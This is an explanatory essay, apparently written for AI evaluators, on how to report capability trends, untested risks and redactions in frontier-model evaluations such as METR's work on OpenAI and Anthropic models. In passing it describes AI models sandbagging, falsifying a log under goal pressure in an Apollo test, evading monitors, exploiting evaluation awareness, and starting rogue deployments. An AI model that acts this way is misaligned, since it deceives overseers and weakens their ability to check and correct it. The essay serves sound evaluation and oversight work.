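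That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models in the same way. Removing the seven faulty tasks, for instance, left GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at about 1.2 times GPT-5's. An evaluator can therefore calculate a confidence interval for the ratio of the two horizons, which will usually be narrower, and publish it alongside the separate intervals.

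METR's argument for low risk held even for fairly fast growth, so it did not need to know which trend was right. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting horizons, then projected each combination forward. It started the projections 60 days early because OpenAI might have been using similarly capable models internally before the release. METR then took the 97.5th percentile, which gave the figure of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. The argument assumed that the trend would not break, but METR said it could not rule out a break and had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

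### How the choice of metric can create a jump

In 2022, a group led by Jason Wei of Google reported that language models acquired some abilities abruptly as they grew, and called these abilities emergent. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. An all-or-nothing score can stay near zero while a model steadily improves, then rise sharply.

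For example, a model may have to get 20 steps right in a row to complete a task:

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

The step-by-step scores rise gradually, while the chance of finishing goes from almost nothing to two in three. Both columns are correct, but if an attack works only when all 20 steps succeed, the right-hand column is the one that matters for safety, and the danger does appear quickly. An evaluator that also reports the step-by-step scores can anticipate it.

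Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress using data from 2023 onward. Three showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit for these three used separate straight lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and were improving two to three times as fast. A single change in training can evidently produce both a sudden gain and a steeper trend. An evaluator using only the fourth measure would have seen much less evidence of either.

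### How the comparison model can mislead

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice the estimate for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and did a lot to create an impression that AI progress was accelerating. A doubling every four months would bring a gain of about 40% in two months, so the new model looks well above trend, but its confidence interval started at 5 hours, below GPT-5.2's estimate of roughly six.

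The two models also came from different companies. When one company overtakes another, the overall trend can steepen even if neither company has sped up. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*. Frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth accelerated as Anthropic's share increased.

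Evaluators can compare a new model with the developer's own earlier models to see whether that developer's progress has changed, and with the best existing model from any company to see whether it has abilities that no earlier model had. METR's projection for April 2026 covered only OpenAI's models, so a reader who took 13 hours 25 minutes as a ceiling for the whole industry would have been wrong by May, when METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

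Neither comparison includes models the public hasn't seen. METR's 60-day allowance was a guess about how long OpenAI might have had such models. METR later had data on three such models at Anthropic, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4, and they affected the trend. According to The Indian Express, their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively.

### METR's finding of a steeper trend at Anthropic

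On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on ever more computing power. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

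METR found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that this is a ratio of two speeds. If scores used to rise by 15 points a year and now rise by 30, the ratio is 2, but that doesn't mean that the models are twice as capable or that each team works twice as fast. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had gained about as much on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

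METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval, as it should be, because the interval doesn't account for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. METR's staff did not all agree on how to interpret the evidence.

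METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and Infobae reports its estimate as around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate. But METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

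Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work, estimating in informal Slack polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Unlike the benchmark scores, the polls also can't show when the trend changed.

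uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, includes METR's list of ways it might be wrong. METR could be overestimating the acceleration because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, because of research progress unrelated to AI, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look fast. It could be underestimating the acceleration because some growth rates had risen again recently, or because AI's practical effects had sometimes grown faster than the index.

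Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of METR's reasoning.

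### Was it a single step at Claude Mythos?

A simpler explanation is that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise continued as before. *Over eight months of progress in two* takes this possibility seriously, citing leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic had temporarily increased computing power faster than usual, later models might return to a slower pace. But the post's author couldn't find reliable figures for the computing power behind recent Anthropic models. The post also warns that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the gain.

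The unreleased models are the best evidence against a single step. Mowshowitz thinks one could have argued for a step at Mythos from the public models alone, though he was always sceptical of it. He says that argument fails once the internal models are included, because scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. The estimated acceleration also rose, from about 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.9 times in METR's estimate.

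A jump combined with a steeper trend is harder to rule out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well. When the steeper slope began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it, the slope was 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models are checkpoints of models that Anthropic released. If so, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

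The redrawn charts are one reader's informal work, and dprkay stresses that the error bars are very large. But the charts show that the estimate depends on whether the analyst allows for a jump and on where the new slope begins. METR's result is therefore better evidence that the trend is steeper than that it is 1.9 times as steep.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepts the steeper trend but offers a different cause. Progress at the industry's frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later, in which case AI assistance might have had little to do with it. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they weren't good enough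 then.

Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but money can also buy staff, data and experiments. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a main factor.

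These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic benefited late from reasoning training, its scores should keep rising at the new rate. If better models are making research faster, each generation should help produce the next one sooner, and the trend should keep getting steeper. METR's evidence that some growth rates had risen again somewhat favours the second explanation. So does dprkay's guess that the acceleration was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and, more recently, about 2 times. With so few models and such large errors, the evidence for a steeper trend is still much stronger than the evidence for its cause.

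### What a steeper trend does to "incremental" verdicts

An evaluator can correctly call every model's gain incremental and still miss an acceleration. The table below starts with GPT-5's horizon and assumes a release every 104 days. In one column horizons double every 207 days, and in the other they double twice as fast.

| Release | Old pace | Twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
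| First | 3.2 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Second | 4.6 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Fourth | 9.2 hours | 37 hours |

At the first release, the faster model is only about 1.4 times as far along, a difference that an interval as wide as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's would easily hide. By the fourth release, the gap is fourfold. An evaluator that compares each model only with its predecessor never sees that gap. Redrawing the trend after every release causes a similar problem, because the trend gradually absorbs the faster pace. It's better to also compare each new model with a fixed, older baseline.

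The word "trend" is ambiguous in Anthropic's system cards. The cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 both reported results in line with the trend, but METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had been running at nearly twice its historical rate since October 2025. Results that match the faster rate are much less reassuring than results that match the historical one.

A steeper trend doesn't by itself make the current model dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the acceleration assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, a news outlet in Utah, METR also found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. A report that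 assesses the current model's risk but not the pace of progress can leave readers unprepared for the next release.

The pace of improvement determines how long a reassuring evaluation stays valid. METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for either of its threat models, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated horizon was 2.9 doublings below that. At one doubling every 207 days, OpenAI would take about 20 months to reach 20 hours. At one every 89 days, it would take eight and a half months, or six and a half after subtracting METR's 60-day allowance for internal models. At twice that pace, subtracting the same allowance would leave little more than two months. METR was right to limit its conclusion to six months, but an evaluator working with a faster developer may need to set a much shorter limit.

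### Wording a report can defend

An evaluator with METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could write:

> The model's 50% time horizon is about 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval 75 to 350 minutes), against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out 104 days earlier. We found no sign of a large jump, but the result fits a doubling time of either four or seven months, so we can't say whether OpenAI's progress has sped up. OpenAI may have had similarly capable models for some time, so we started our projection 60 days early. If the trend holds, we expect OpenAI's models to stay below 20 hours until at least April 2026. Our conclusion depends on OpenAI's assurances about training and internal use, which we have not verified.

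This is longer than "a low-risk incremental improvement", but a reader can see what would overturn it. If there is room for only a short phrase, the evaluator can still add the facts that readers need most:

| Short phrase | What to add |
|---|---|
| "An incremental improvement" | Which earlier model it improves on, by how much, and whether training or access has changed |
| "In line with the trend" | The rate of that trend, the dates it covers, and whose models it includes |
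| "No sudden gain" | How large a gain the test could have detected |
| "Progress has accelerated" | The index, the two periods compared, the interval, and whether a one-off step would also fit |
| "Low risk if trends continue" | The date when the conclusion expires, and the result that would end it sooner |

For Anthropic, a defensible short version would be: "On Anthropic's own index, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes unreleased models. AI assistance probably explains most of the current speed-up, but we are much less sure of that than of the speed-up itself."

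## Stating what was not tested

The statement "We found no evidence that the model can help make a biological weapon" in an evaluation report is true if the evaluator searched hard and found nothing. It is also true if nobody looked, the test broke down, or the evaluator took the developer's word for it.

### Four statuses

An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by giving each question one of four statuses. The report that METR wrote on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains an example of each:

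| Status | Example from METR's report | Wording that makes the status clear |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Misuse, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "We did not test whether..." |
| Tested but inconclusive | Exactly how OpenAI's Codex harness compares with METR's own, since the tasks differed | "We tested this but can't tell, because..." |
| Tested and not found | Signs of sandbagging in the model's reasoning | "We saw no case in this many runs, under these conditions" |
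| Accepted on the developer's word | That OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | "The developer told us this, and we did not check it" |

A question that the evaluator settled by asking the developer is still untested, because the evaluator gathered no evidence of its own. An inconclusive test is different because readers can learn something from how it failed, as they can from METR's failed measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

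An evaluator can test for a behavior and still rely on the developer's word to interpret the result. METR searched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning for signs of sandbagging and found none, but it also relied on OpenAI's assurance that training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If that assurance were false, the search result would be much weaker evidence against sandbagging. METR acknowledged that its evidence on this point was weak and that it was "not as confident as we'd like to be".

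### What "not found" rules out

"Not found" means little without the number of attempts. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that it never appears in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this limit, the evaluator would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing n clean runs. When n is large, the limit is about 3/n.

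| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the rate | Chance of at least one occurrence in the next 100 uses, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

A hundred clean runs don't rule out a behaviour that would very probably appear in the next hundred uses. To bring the upper limit on the behaviour's rate down to one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million clean runs.

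The runs also have to be independent. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a hypothetical model, Alder 2, can break into a defended company network without human help. The model attacks ten simulated networks ten times each and never succeeds. If all 100 attempts were independent, the upper limit on its success rate would be 3%. But if success depends almost entirely on the network, ten attempts on one network provide little more information than one attempt. The limit is then closer to 26%, so the model might be able to break into a quarter of similar networks. The evaluator should report the number of networks as well as the number of attempts.

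A test also has to be able to recognise the behaviour it looks for. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that METR's automated monitor reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. If the monitor never missed a case, the upper limit on the rate of sandbagging is about 0.38%. If it caught 79% of cases, as a similar METR monitor did with artificial examples, the limit is about 0.48%. Neither figure applies if the model can always hide its sandbagging from the monitor. METR did not take rigorous countermeasures against such a model, but argued that hiding so well would have required an unlikely leap in ability.

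Evaluators can sometimes learn more from reading the runs they have than from doing more. METR identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed. METR usually makes six attempts per task, and six failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 39% on any one task. METR was confident that these were real limits of the model because it had examined why the attempts failed.

Even a very low upper limit applies only to the conditions tested. In a test by Apollo, GPT-5 was put under pressure to falsify a log. The model was honest by default. When Apollo gave it a goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service, it acted deceptively 3.4% of the time, and when the prompt made the goal its only measure of success, the rate rose to 20.7%. A tester who used only the default prompt and saw 100 honest runs would correctly calculate an upper limit of 3%, about one-seventh of the rate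 under the strongest prompt.

### Where the gaps arise

The largest gaps are usually whole threat models that the evaluator did not assess. METR left sabotage of an AI developer's own work out of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, although it had assessed this danger for GPT-5. It explained that deciding which kinds of sabotage to cover was harder, and that a convincing assessment might need much closer work with the developer. Without this explanation, someone comparing the two reports might take the omission as a sign that the danger was no longer a concern.

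Gaps between the tested version and the released one are almost as common. In 2024, the American and British government institutes published two joint reports with prominent caveats. In the report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their work "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time" that covered "a narrow set of domains". They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe to release. They also wrote that they had tested a pre-deployment version and that an updated one might give different results. But in their methods section, they identify the tested model as the version Anthropic released, so readers can't tell whether the two differed.

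US AISI and UK AISI (2024) were more specific in their report on OpenAI's o1, explaining that the early version they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and that a version better optimised for tools might score higher. They added that their report "makes no claims about the performance of other versions of o1". The tested version also lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one. The tool problems could have made o1 look less capable than the released model, while the missing safeguards could have made it look easier to misuse. The institutes did not test o1's safeguards, although they had tested Sonnet's.

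The o1 report also shows how a harness can create gaps in testing. In the American cyber tests, each attempt ended after 100 messages, so the results don't cover attacks that need more. Both institutes spent far less on each task than a person would have cost, and warned that this could understate the model's ability. They also noted that their error bars did not include the effect of a different agent design. Without that note, readers may assume that narrow error bars also cover the evaluator's choice of harness.

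Testing one agent for a few hours doesn't show what a group of agents could do over a week, when they can divide up the work and correct one another's mistakes. Evaluators who don't test this should at least direct readers to someone who did. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of ten governments and government bodies, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* to acknowledge what they exclude. The guidance lists agent, safeguard and propensity tests among its own exclusions and names four other publications that cover agent tests.

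Evaluators easily overlook language and type of input because their own choices seem normal to them. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) recommends describing the languages and writing style of the prompts, and whether the right answers depend on time or place. A model that refuses a dangerous request in formal English might answer the same request written in another language, in slang or in a photographed handwritten note. An evaluator that used only typed English should state this even if it had no reason to expect different results from other inputs.

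Some gaps in testing would remain even if evaluators had more time with a finished model. METR said that by the time it got access to GPT-5, the best moment to act on risks from internal use or theft had passed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wanted to know whether further training might simply teach models to evade OpenAI's monitoring. It called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because outsiders would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. A report should distinguish gaps like this from those that another week of testing would fill.

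Finally, the developer can change the product after the evaluation. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines undisclosed changes that affect what users experience. A provider may alter the model itself, for example by compressing it, or change a filter, the system prompt or the rule that decides which model answers. The paper covers nine companies that offer models through an API. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model it was serving was the one in its safety documents. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently stood for. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving through several versions of the underlying model.

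Abraham and Bucknall could see only public documents and ordinary API responses, so their findings are evidence that outsiders can't check for secret changes, not that companies often make them. One person scored the companies and a co-author then audited the evidence, so individual scores could be somewhat off. Six of the nine companies also had terms of service that could discourage retesting by restricting benchmarking or competitive uses.

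An evaluator can give the exact identifier of the version it tested and list the changes that would invalidate its findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that findings lapse automatically when one of these changes occurs.

### What METR asked OpenAI to confirm

For GPT-5, which METR evaluated for three weeks, METR identified three assumptions that its risk assessment depended on and asked OpenAI for information about each. The first two columns below summarise what OpenAI published in the system card, and the third gives the consequence of a wrong answer:

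| METR's assumption | OpenAI's answers | If the answers were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not given GPT-5 a reason to hide relevant information or otherwise made the results misleading | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | GPT-5 could be more capable or less honest than it appeared |
| There was no reason to expect a large jump in the ability to sandbag or sabotage research | The measured capabilities fitted the growth in effective training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR's monitor could have missed deliberate underperformance |
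| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | No known evidence directly contradicted the core results, and no known technique or internal tool drastically improved performance | METR could have underestimated GPT-5 by testing it with inferior tools |

"No known evidence" covers only what the people answering knew. "Direct" training pressure leaves room for indirect pressure, and a technique can improve performance moderately without improving it "drastically". A company can reasonably insist on these qualifications, but the evaluator has to repeat them. An evaluator that wrote only that OpenAI had confirmed its results would be claiming more than OpenAI had.

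METR used a similar list for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and added questions about whether OpenAI relied on the model for critical safety work and whether the model could perform security-critical functions without human oversight. But the published answer about how easily METR could monitor the model's reasoning still refers to GPT-5. The reference is probably left over from the earlier list, but taken literally, the answer gives no assurance about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Evaluators can prevent this kind of error by attaching a date and a model version to every answer.

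According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading. That was reasonable, since each answer, if true, ruled out one way the tests could have been misleading. But METR still had to trust OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the top two of which they think are not yet feasible. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. For now, evaluators of frontier models will have to trust some of what companies tell them, and they should state which claims they could not verify.

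### A form for each untested area

For each untested area, a reader needs to know what the evaluator left out, why, which way the gap could shift the conclusion, and who could close it and how. Suppose the evaluator of Alder 2 had ten business days with a helpful-only version and stopped each attempt after eight hours. Its 100 attempts all failed, and it concluded that the model could not break into a defended company network without human help. It could fill in the form like this:

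| What it left out | Why | Which way this could shift the conclusion | Who could close the gap, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts longer than eight hours | Too little time with the model | Towards more danger: in 14 of the 100 attempts, the model was still making progress when time ran out | The evaluator, by rerunning those 14 with a 48-hour limit |
| Several agents working together | The harness could run only one | Towards more danger, by an unknown amount | The evaluator, with three more weeks and a higher rate limit |
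| Whether the developer had a better harness | The developer said it knew of none, and the evaluator did not check | Towards more danger if the developer was wrong | The developer, by letting the evaluator try its internal harness |
| Filters on the released product | The developer had not finished them | Towards less danger from ordinary customers, but not from a thief who runs the model without filters | A safeguard tester, using the released product |
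| Instructions in other languages | None of the testers spoke them | Probably very little, since the model is unlikely to attack better in a language it knows less well | An evaluator with suitable staff, by translating a few tasks |
| Updates after release | They had not happened yet | Either way | The developer, by announcing changes and giving the evaluator each new version |

The third column is the most useful, because it separates gaps that could overturn the conclusion from gaps that make it more cautious than necessary. The 14 unfinished attempts are the most urgent gap. If half had eventually succeeded, the success rate would have been 7%, more than twice the 3% limit that the evaluator would get by treating every attempt as an independent failure. The evaluator should report that gap first and can cover languages in a sentence at the end. If it doesn't know which kind a gap is,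 it should say so.

A hurried evaluator might have covered all six rows with one vague limitation:

> Our evaluation was limited in time and scope, and the results may not generalise to all settings.

Here is a useful version of the part about time:

> We stopped every attempt after eight hours because we had only ten business days with the model. In 14 of 100 attempts, Alder 2 was still making progress at that point, so our conclusion may be too reassuring. We could check this by rerunning those attempts with a 48-hour limit. Until then, readers should not apply our conclusion to attackers who can leave the model running for days.

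The first version would be true of any evaluation. The second gives the developer a reason to extend the evaluator's access, and a company that runs its own network can learn from it to watch for a specific kind of attacker.

### How financial auditors handle missing evidence

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly, but sometimes can't get the evidence to do so. Under *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), published by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, the auditor's response then depends on what errors they might have missed. If those errors could be material (large enough to matter to people who use the accounts) but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the problem. Errors are pervasive if they aren't confined to particular items, could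 affect a substantial part of the accounts or are fundamental to understanding them. If the errors could be both material and pervasive, the auditor must withdraw or issue a disclaimer of opinion, stating that they have no opinion on the accounts.

An auditor might give a qualified opinion if it could not check one foreign investment, but would probably disclaim an opinion if most of the company's records were lost. The evaluator of Alder 2 should give a qualified opinion because tests of long attempts are missing. If it learned that a bug had weakened the checkpoint in every run, it would have to disclaim an opinion.

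Evaluators could borrow several of the auditors' rules. The PCAOB, which oversees audits of American public companies, bans the phrase "subject to" from qualified opinions because it is not clear or forceful enough (*AS 3105*). A qualification must also address the possible effects of the missing evidence, not just the restriction on the audit. An evaluator following this rule would write "except for attacks that might have succeeded after eight hours" rather than "except for the limited time we had." The auditor, not the client, has to describe the scope of the audit. By the same rule, a developer's one-sentence summary, like Anthropic's for Opus 5.5, could not replace the evaluator's own scope statement.

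The standards are stricter when the company causes the gap. Under the Irish standard, an auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor generally reports the refusal to the people who oversee the company and looks for another way to get the evidence. Under the American standard, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client significantly limits the audit. An AI evaluator could follow the same steps.

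Auditors distinguish between a narrow job and a restricted one. An auditor hired to report only on a balance sheet can give a clean opinion if they can see all the information behind it. Similarly, METR and Anthropic had agreed on an AI R&D assessment of Opus 5.5, so leaving out alignment did not mean that Anthropic had blocked anything. SecureBio's lost day with GPT-6 Astra was different because it took time from work that SecureBio had already agreed to do.

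The analogy is weaker in other respects. An auditor works from finished accounts and agreed accounting rules, which help it judge whether an error is material or pervasive. Evaluators have no complete list of a model's dangers and no agreed standard for how safe a model must be. Accounts also cover a fixed period, while a developer can change a model the day after the evaluator's report. The law requires many companies to publish audited accounts, which makes a disclaimer hard to ignore, but an AI developer may be able to release its model even if the evaluator withdraws.

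The Irish auditing standard forbids a clean opinion on part of the accounts alongside a disclaimer on the whole, because the two would contradict each other. Copying this rule would do harm, because hardly any evaluator could give an opinion on whether a frontier model is safe overall. The two government institutes in effect declined to do so in 2024, but their cyber results were still worth publishing. Evaluators should instead follow the balance-sheet example by choosing a narrow claim and qualifying or disclaiming only that.

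Another auditing rule also applies well to AI. In extremely rare cases, an auditor has enough evidence on each of several uncertainties but must still decline to give an opinion, because together they could have a much larger effect. Longer attempts, teams of agents and a better harness might each make Alder 2 only slightly more dangerous, but with all of them at once, it might break into most of the ten networks. An evaluator that considers its untested areas only one by one would miss the combined risk.

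### Objections to listing the gaps

Long lists of limitations can turn into boilerplate that nobody reads. The 2024 government reports already show signs of this, since their disclaimers share much of the same wording. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The o1 report offers a solution by putting the tool problems and missing safeguards under a separate heading from the general disclaimer. A limitation that would still be true in a report on a different model is a general caveat and can go in a standard note. Only gaps that could change the conclusion need the full form. Because the evaluator decides which gaps those are, it should still list the others briefly for readers who disagree.

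A list of gaps could also help people misuse the model, especially if the gaps are in safeguard testing. If an evaluator writes that it did not test a filter in Welsh, attackers may try Welsh. But the filter may work in Welsh, and anyone with an account could have tried it anyway. If the report left out the gap, customers would wrongly assume that the evaluator had tested Welsh. Publishing the methods of a successful attack is much more dangerous than publishing a gap. ISED recommends withholding details that would help attackers from the public and sharing them securely with the developer or trusted government bodies. The evaluator could publish the number of languages it tested and give their names only to the developer. Gaps in capability testing are usually safer to disclose, since learning that nobody tested a team of agents doesn't tell an attacker how to build one.

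The last objection is right that nobody can list risks that nobody has thought of, and METR acknowledged in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report that there might be paths to an AI takeover that it had not covered. But an evaluator can list what it tested and state that everything else is untested, which covers unknown risks without naming them. Auditors similarly distinguish unknown outcomes from withheld evidence. Under the American standard, an auditor can give a clean opinion while the outcome of a lawsuit, for example, is still unknown, provided the evidence available now supports what management says about it. If management withholds existing evidence, the auditor may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An AI evaluator can likewise always list the evidence it asked for and didn't get, even though it can't be expected to list every danger that might emerge after release.

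## Reporting around information that cannot be published

Sometimes an evaluator gets the evidence it asked for but can't publish it. Readers then see a conclusion without some of the reasons behind it, and they may not realise anything is missing unless the evaluator tells them.

### What stays out of a report

Publishing some details of an evaluation would help attackers. A biology tester can report that a model helped novices with a laboratory step without printing the model's advice, and a safeguard tester can report that a filter failed without printing the prompt that got past it. Developers also have to protect customer data and have good reason to keep legal advice private.

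Evaluators also keep some information secret, such as test questions that later models could learn in training. They can publish a few samples and describe the rest.

Trade secrets are harder to handle because they can also be evidence about risk. Suppose a developer finds a way to train equally good models with half the computing power. Competitors would want to know the method, but the discovery is also a reason to expect dangerous abilities sooner, so an evaluator can't fully explain its forecast without mentioning it. A person familiar with past dealings between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters in October 2026 that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

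The developer usually decides what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which is a normal term in the technology industry. Developers also have reason to worry about how well evaluators protect what they learn. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers had systematically probed its systems. They also tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

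### Checking, redacting and blocking

A developer can have three rights over an evaluator's draft. A right to check lets it point out confidential facts and mistakes, but the evaluator decides what to change. A right to redact lets it remove specific information while the rest of the report still appears. A right to block lets it stop the whole report, including conclusions that reveal nothing confidential.

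"Review" can mean a right to check a report for confidential information or a right to block its conclusions, so readers need to know which right the developer had and how it used it. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually clear about this. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would look only for confidential information and not judge the conclusions about safety. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, though by METR's account it only checked for confidential information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

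A developer's right to block publication can matter even if it is never used, because an evaluator may write more cautiously if it knows that the developer can refuse the result. A developer that uses the right can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. If seven of ten evaluations are favourable and the developer blocks two of the three unfavourable ones, 88% of the published reports are favourable, compared with 70% of all the evaluations. Readers could allow for this if they knew that two reports were missing, so an evaluator should at least be free to announce that an evaluation took place.

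METR had even less freedom to report on its earliest work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's pilots with GPT-4 and Claude were all under non-disclosure agreements, and that it had no right to share its findings with anyone outside the companies.

Redactions also do more harm if the evaluator is not allowed to disclose them. METR and Redwood Research agreed to this condition for their pilot inside OpenAI in summer 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, though they expected more transparency in future.

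### Terms that METR has accepted

For its broadest project of 2026, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR gave the developers no right to block publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust.

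METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. METR sent each company a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to comments.

Any company could leave METR's project without explanation until it had approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether the four named companies were the only ones that started. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting them. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR said that it depends on good working relationships with the companies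 and that this had influenced such decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

Leaving out a claim that an evaluator can't defend is good editing, but it biases the report if unflattering claims are held to a stricter standard than flattering ones. The report can then be too favorable overall even if every sentence is accurate. METR deserves credit for disclosing these choices. Without that disclosure, a reader might take the lack of comparisons to mean that the companies were about equally safe.

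When an evaluator reviews a developer's report, the developer may also redact its own document. METR read the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed both Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because evaluation awareness might have weakened them. METR also wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

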